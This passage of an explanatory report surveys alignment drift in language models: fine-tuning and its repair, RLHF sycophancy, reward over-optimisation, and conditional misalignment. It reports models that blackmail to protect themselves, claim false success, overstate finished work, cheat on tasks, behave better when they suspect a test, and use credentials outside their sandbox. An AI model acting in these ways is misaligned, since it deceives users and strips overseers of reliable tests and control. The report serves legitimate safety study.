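There is less evidence that PACT solves the problem Guo and colleagues found. In its one test with no harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 news-sorting examples raised unsafe answers only from 7% to 8%, so PACT had very little to prevent. The increase was probably small because the test used a LoRA and a narrow task.

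### Repairing a model afterwards

Repair can take surprisingly few examples. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to zero with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. The model evidently retained some of what it needed to refuse. But further fine-tuning can bring unsafe answers back. The versions with 256 extra safety examples also started with no unsafe answers, but gave some after fine-tuning on another 100 harmless examples. A developer would have to test the model after every update and repeat the repair when necessary.

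Seth and colleagues compared several kinds of repair. A weight patch adds the difference between a safety-trained reference model and the original, which takes seconds. Safer retraining repeats the fine-tuning with a constraint that protects safety. Unlearning trains the finished model not to produce harmful answers. The table shows average refusal rates on harmful requests for the Llama models.

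| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Weight patch | Safer retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | 80% | 78% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| 8B, law | 80% | 52% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| 8B, programming | 80% | 51% | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| 3B, programming | 78% | 14% | 68% | 89% | 99% |

Most of the repaired models refuse more often than the original did. Seth and colleagues warn that their average doesn't distinguish improvement from excessive refusal, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. Some methods preserved or improved performance on the task, but another reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

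### Measuring drift after an update

A developer must notice drift before repairing it. Kaplan's instrument tries to separate drift from chance variation between runs. One of its tests asks 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take more power or resources than its task needs. Each model takes the test twice. The two runs differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points across 40 models and settings, so the instrument reads close to zero when nothing has changed.

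Kaplan then created drift in known amounts by fine-tuning Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share with subtly harmful answers. He compared each model with a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers, which isolates the effect of the harmful answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the models declined power or resources they didn't need.

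| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked unaffected until harmful answers made up most of its training data. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights showed a large change. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, hid about four fifths of the drift when 75% of the training answers were harmful. The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so the model didn't seem to be concealing bad plans. One possible explanation for the difference between the two modes is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it.

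Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its safety test and then misbehave when that setting changes, even though its weights stay the same. Kaplan recommends testing models with full reasoning and with reasoning shortened or disabled.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also lowered refusals of harmful requests. After training only on correct medical advice, refusals fell by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. These comparisons were not planned, and the test had only 35 questions, but the results agree with the studies above.

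Harmful examples had much less effect when placed in the context than when used for training. When Kaplan put 100 exchanges of bad medical advice before each question, the unmodified Qwen's score on the same test changed by less than one point. The model left 55 of 790 questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens. This test used far fewer examples than the fine-tuning and left reasoning enabled, so it doesn't show that bad examples in the context are always harmless.

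Readings of internal activations, similar to persona vectors, revealed the change in Qwen even with 75% harmful data, when the answers it gave after reasoning looked normal. But training on correct advice also shifted the power-seeking reading, by about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content. A developer would therefore need to compare against a model trained on harmless data to tell a harmful change from a false alarm.

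### When a model learns from its users

All of this assumes that a developer updates a model, tests the new version and then releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models whose weights change as people use them. It distinguishes these changes from a memory feature, which only adds text to the context. An operator can delete a harmful note from a model's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from its weights.

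Suppose a coding assistant learns from whether users accept its answers. Some users object when it refuses to discuss a security flaw, many of them with good reason. Users tend to be more satisfied when it answers, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. Six months later, its original safety report no longer describes its behavior accurately, even though nobody has attacked it or deliberately changed it.

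Constant testing would help, but the assistant could also learn from the tests. It might become more careful when a question looks like an evaluation and more careless with real users. Developers would then be relying on tests that no longer measured how it behaves in real use, as in the Alignment Drift Hypothesis.

The initiative's proposals include a drift limit. A model could keep learning as long as it stayed within a set distance of the version that evaluators had tested, and crossing the limit would trigger a new evaluation. It is hard to choose what to measure. In the experiment that tracked Qwen3 8B's weights, the weights moved a long way before the model's safety score fell much, so a limit on weights could give an early warning, but it might also stop a lot of harmless learning. A limit on behaviour would be closer to what people care about, but it could be triggered late, and Kaplan's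 results suggest that it would have to cover every reasoning setting in use.

Evaluators must also compare the current model with the version they originally tested. If a model lost one point of safety every week, a test that could detect only changes of three points or more would usually miss each weekly loss, even though the total would reach 26 points after half a year.

The initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour to the data that caused it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues have developed a score that could make such logs more useful. The score estimates whether learning from a given training example would push the weights more towards a harmful version of the model or a safer one. A developer could use such scores to hold back risky examples before the model learns from them, including ones a content filter would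 miss.

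## Whether human feedback itself causes drift

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people approve of, which are sometimes not the answers the developer wants. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then makes the model agree more often. This change to the weights is update drift. It can also make session drift more likely, for example if the model learns to give way whenever a user objects.

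### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. A reward model that matches their choices scores agreement 0.2 points higher, because σ(0.2) is about 0.55. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The raters' slight preference therefore raises the rate of agreement from 20% to about 65%.

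Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. For any prompt, the best policy changes the share of agreeing answers by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees before training, so a model that is confident of the facts changes little. Because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make a model more sycophantic under strong optimisation, even if correcting answers have higher rewards on average.

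Real reward models sometimes give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts in which the user was wrong and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

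People's choices show the same bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, close to the preference in the invented example.

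Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the sycophantic answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction included no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

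Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to repeat a user's mistake, but the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 made such repetition more likely.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest account. The rollout in ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

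OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Adding a new reward signal can change which behaviour scores highest, even if the existing signals stay the same. Suppose honest criticism scores 0.3 points above flattery on the main reward but 0.5 points below it in users' ratings. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, criticism still scores 0.05 points higher overall. If they count 0.7 times as much, flattery scores 0.05 points higher.

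OpenAI's tests missed the change. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials relied on measures like thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive trial, and later described this as "the wrong call".

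OpenAI could establish these facts from its own records, but it was less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to increase sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more firmly that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The fuller account reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

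OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Training on users' reactions

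An experiment at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect of users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and randomly assigned users to the versions. Each version received at least a million prompts.

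Compared with no weight, a weight of 0.1 made hearts 9.7% more common, and a weight of 0.3 made them 28% more common. Users leave hearts on about one message in 1,000, so the larger increase means about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone. In offline tests, safety scores fell for both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, which users seldom reward. Too much optimisation produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to end a conversation.

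Testing more harmful kinds of approval-seeking on real people would raise ethical problems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, instead trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a ticket-booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

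The harm could also be selective. When only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-like task rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not get worse. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, improved those scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour.

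Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often worked better. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of booking. Williams and colleagues designed some users to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment shows what training can do when such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

### Reward over-optimisation

Training can also go wrong when the ratings are sound, because a reward model only approximates them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model standing in for human raters. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which served as the true reward, rose at first and later fell, even while the smaller model's score kept rising.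 For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

true reward = d(c₁ − c₂ ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and c₁ and c₂ are constants for a given set-up. In an invented example with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.3, the true reward peaks at about 3.1 when d is near 10.3. It has dropped to 2.0 by d = 20 and returns to zero near d = 28, where training has lost all its benefit.

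The curve describes movement during training, so a released model with fixed weights doesn't move down it. Successive versions could, if a company kept training them against the same old reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh comparisons and training a new reward model between rounds of training would delay the decline. In the example, splitting the training into four rounds would move the peak to about d = 41 and quadruple its height, if every round gained as much as the first. The researchers expect this pattern to fail if the rounds become too short.

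Later work has extended the law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so dispensing with the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

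√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons can't gain much by training for longer. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by just 40%.

Experiments by Aouad and colleagues confirmed the diminishing returns. In the main test, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training the language model itself. They only selected or reweighted answers the model had already written.

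Gao and colleagues acknowledge that none of this covers mistakes in the ratings themselves. If people prefer flattery, a better reward model will learn that preference more accurately, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct it.

### Sycophancy from other sources

Sycophancy has sources other than human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from before post-training to release, on multiple-choice questions. Models with only pre-training already shifted towards answers suggested in the prompt, and a professor's suggestion moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied that it didn't seem right. Every post-trained version changed a correct answer after that reply more often than the model it came from.

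Giving way like this is a simple form of session drift, and it appeared before any preference training. Among the Tülu 3 models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave way most, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo 2, the problem grew at every training stage. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in conversations of only two turns.

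For OLMo 3 7B, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the increase in sycophancy to the preference stage. Six alternative methods of preference training made the model at least as sycophantic as the original method did. The sycophancy came from a teacher model through data that was neutral with respect to sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, and can raise it even when no human rater has rewarded flattery.

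### Correcting the reward

Defenders of RLHF see these cases as failures of particular reward signals that developers can find and fix. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within a week of releasing it, and the company's later training improved ChatGPT's replies in long, sensitive conversations.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually traced the rise to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The word also spread to answers without that personality, perhaps because OpenAI reused the models' own answers as training examples.

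OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. The company designed this reward itself, so drift can come from sources other than users' ratings. Undeserved agreement is much harder to search for than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count.

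Better judgement of answers could greatly reduce sycophancy without any change to the training method. Sharma and colleagues selected the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic when the Claude 2 reward model chose them, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge always preferred the truth. The reward model was also less sycophantic when the conversations it scored included a request for truthful answers.

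Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the invented example where raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, it would be 0.2 points. This method requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested the penalty in training. It would also only keep sycophancy at its level before RLHF, so it wouldn't remove any that supervised fine-tuning had introduced.

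Using several reward models can make their individual errors harder to exploit. But if all of them learned from the same raters, they will share the raters' bias, and averaging their scores won't remove it.

### Evidence that would show a limit of RLHF itself

Researchers would have to improve the feedback step by step and find that the drift stops shrinking to show that RLHF itself has a limit. They could train copies of one model on ratings from users judging their own conversations, from independent raters, and from experts with the time and tools to check facts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings of their own conversations would produce more sycophancy than independent ratings, because people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. Researchers should stop training each copy when its true reward peaks, so that over-optimisation doesn't distort the comparison.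 They could measure how much sycophancy was present before RLHF by testing a copy with only supervised fine-tuning.

If sycophancy fell towards zero as the raters improved, the feedback would be at fault. If it stayed well above the supervised copy's level even with expert raters and plenty of comparisons, RLHF itself would be the more likely cause.

Such a limit is most likely in work that people can't check. In the booking task, users who couldn't see the tool's error message rewarded a lie as if it were a success. Showing them the message would have helped, but collecting more of their ratings would not. Even an expert with every record, though, may be unable to tell sound strategic advice from advice that is merely convincing. Sharma and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when crowd workers without internet access chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions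 became harder. If the same happened with experts who had good tools, RLHF would reward persuasion over truth on those tasks, and developers would need some signal other than human judgement to correct it.

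## Whether repairs hold in conditions training did not cover

A model can misbehave after release even if its training feedback was sound and its test results were good. The improvement may depend on something the training prompts share, such as their length, their chat format or the absence of tools. When users send prompts that differ in that respect, the old behaviour may come back.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed that reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance in the conditions it covers while worsening it in others. They took two sets of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for a label, A or B. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers A questions correctly and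 refuses B questions, while Bob does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

In an idealized version of this experiment, each character i has a score that sets its probability w_i, and training changes the score at the rate

w_i · (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the average reward the character earns on the training prompts and r̄ is the model's overall average. The character with the higher reward gradually takes over. Its behaviour on other prompts doesn't appear in the formula, so training does nothing to correct it.

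Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model whose behaviour depended on the year in the prompt. After training on tasks from 2025, it still performed badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027. A developer who kept training such a model on its latest failures would still see it fail on later years' tasks. The researchers had trained these models to fail this way, so the results show that a repair can be this narrow but don't establish how narrow repairs usually are.

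Ordinary RLHF has a better record. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that it generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data in summarization and instruction following, especially when the difference was large, though it made models' answers less varied. One reason performance might still suffer is that the reward model learned from the answers of earlier or different models but has to score the current model's answers. A more recent theoretical paper, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026), includes an error term for this mismatch.

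### Safety training on chat and behaviour on agent tasks

The clearest realistic failure comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used RLHF on chat-like prompts to repair a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. According to *Conditional misalignment*, this reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of the model as an agent. If a model had misbehaved in 20% of agent runs before such a repair, it could still misbehave in 14% afterwards.

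Anthropic found a similar gap in models it had released. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 4 models in fictional scenarios where an agent could protect itself or reach its goal through serious misconduct, such as blackmail. The models sometimes engaged in such misconduct. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in unfamiliar agent tasks the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about how an AI in such a story behaves. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

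They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model chose misconduct, averaged over three sets of scenarios.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
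| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The two best datasets do equally well on this test, but training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit. The model trained on advice did best in an audit of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had also been trained on scenarios like the test. It almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

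The advice data worked even though the user faced the dilemma, not the AI. But when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. They think the data helped because it taught the reasons for good behaviour, which apply in more situations than any single example.

More varied training also helped. When the team added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to its chat-based reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour as an agent improved slightly but significantly faster, even though it never needed the tools. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

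These results support the argument that broader training can fix drift under new conditions. However, they come from the company that trained the models, and Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, have since described four more kinds of failure in leading models working as agents.

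### Misbehaviour that returns with a familiar cue

A repaired model may also misbehave only when a prompt resembles the data that caused the problem. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate was 25%. When only 20% of the examples were insecure code, the rate with that system prompt was still 22.3%.

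Repairing the model afterwards worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts and appeared only 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the repair was incomplete, but many developers would accept a rate that low for minor faults.

A developer who knows what the bad data looked like can include similar cues in the tests. Testing is much harder when a large dataset contains a few unnoticed bad examples, because nobody knows which cues to try.

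### Changing the description of the task

Another approach, inoculation prompting, aims to stop the model from learning the wrong general lesson. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though it still often used capitals.

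Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Preventative steering uses the same idea, but adds a direction to the activations instead of words to the prompt. The meaning of the instruction seems to matter. An instruction that described the fault in insecure code prevented most emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention the fault had no such effect. A second 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction's effect on the original model predicts how well it will work in training, so developers can compare instructions before training.

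MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating on the programming tasks was acceptable. *Conditional misalignment* reports that this reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from pre-training to associate cheating with bad character. A model that cheats against its instructions may therefore learn to be untrustworthy in general, while one that cheats with permission is only doing what the task allows. Permission seems to work only when it is part of the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, which did not prevent misalignment once the model had learned to cheat.

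Inoculation can turn the training instruction into a trigger for misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When the same instruction appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if it had trained on another model's answers, and to 11.6% if it had trained on its own. The rate was also lower when the training data included written reasoning, at 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with 6.3% with the reasoning removed.

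The triggers can be hard to predict. In one experiment the researchers instructed models to adopt an unexpected character, and the unwanted persona later returned in some models when a prompt told them never to adopt one. An operator could therefore trigger the behaviour with a system prompt meant to prevent it. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers and reasoning, so their model may have had weaker triggers, but *Conditional misalignment* did not test that.

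### When a model suspects a test

Suspicion of being tested can also act as a cue. In November 2026, Anthropic tested its new Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment that is supposed to keep an agent's work separate from other systems. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In tests of a pre-release version, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

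A simple calculation shows why such suspicion matters. The failure rate in a test is

s · q₁ + (1 − s) · q₀

where s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, q₁ is its failure rate in those runs, and q₀ is its failure rate in the rest. Suppose that s is 96% and the overall failure rate is 3.1%. If suspicion makes no difference, q₀ is also 3.1%. If the model never fails when it suspects a test, all the failures come from the other 4% of runs, and q₀ is about 78%. The same test result fits both cases, and q₀ matters most if the model rarely suspects a test in real use. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, so this is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

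A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that the improvement is false, either. A model can note that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic also reported significant awareness of being tested in Mythos 5, which still had the 39% failure rate. Better training could have produced the whole improvement, or Mythos 5.2 could have become more careful only when it suspects a test.

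A model can recognize a test without saying so in its output. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also examined internal activations for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judging model connected Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But the blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

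Researchers can measure the effect by changing a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. If that also holds for Mythos 5.2, it behaves better in tests than in real use.

Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos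 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, which gave it an excuse to do harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise developers not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation on the grounds that the model recognized it as one. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

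### Rewards on work that is hard to check

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that leading models still misbehave in ordinary work despite good test results. He found that on long, difficult tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their results, played down problems or claimed to have finished when they hadn't. They also cheated fairly often on very hard tasks without making clear that they had. Reviews by a second copy of the model helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed misleading write-ups.

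Some of this looks like session drift. Opus 4.5 tended to stop early when its 200,000-token context was nearly full, and then generate excuses for not continuing. Opus 4.6, which had a million-token context, tended to do the same after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Greenblatt tried several prompts to prevent this, but the model often generated reasons to ignore them. He eventually found approaches that greatly improved its behaviour, but they slowed the work and caused other problems.

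Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. On such tasks, a confident report that skips the hardest part may earn at least as much reward as an honest one. He says that in practice, inoculation prompting and character training (which teaches a model a consistent set of values) have not overcome these bad incentives.

His evidence is personal experience, mostly with one company's models, and he says his unusually demanding use makes the problems more common and more visible. It also doesn't always show whether a failure is misbehaviour or lack of ability. He gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks about as hard relative to the models' abilities as those he was setting. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in work so hard to check that even experts often disagree about it.

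Developers' strongest reply is that character training has changed behaviour in situations it never covered. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests of serious misconduct that Claude 4 had failed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also showed that training a model on documents about its intended values can change what it learns from later training. Two models with identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents. But in neither case did training reward the opposite behaviour, as Greenblatt believes real training does. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

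In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking those rules. In one test, the reward favoured answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on the rules reached 60% in the same number of steps, and by step 120 their rate was about the same as the original model's. Continuing to reward following the rules on some other prompts held the rate to 65%.

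The character-trained models also learned to produce arguments that their rules did not apply. Such arguments came before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. Putting the rules back in the prompt did not undo the effect of the reward, and harmful answers stayed well above their earlier level.

In a second test, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and character training again did not prevent it. Adding conversations that rewarded following the rules didn't reduce the cheating either, perhaps because they were single exchanges rather than long coding tasks. But on written tasks unlike the coding tasks, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model.

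These results support Greenblatt's claim about behaviour that training rewards directly, and the developers' claim about some other behaviour. The experiment used one small model and deliberately bad rewards, so a larger model trained with mostly sound rewards might keep its rules better.
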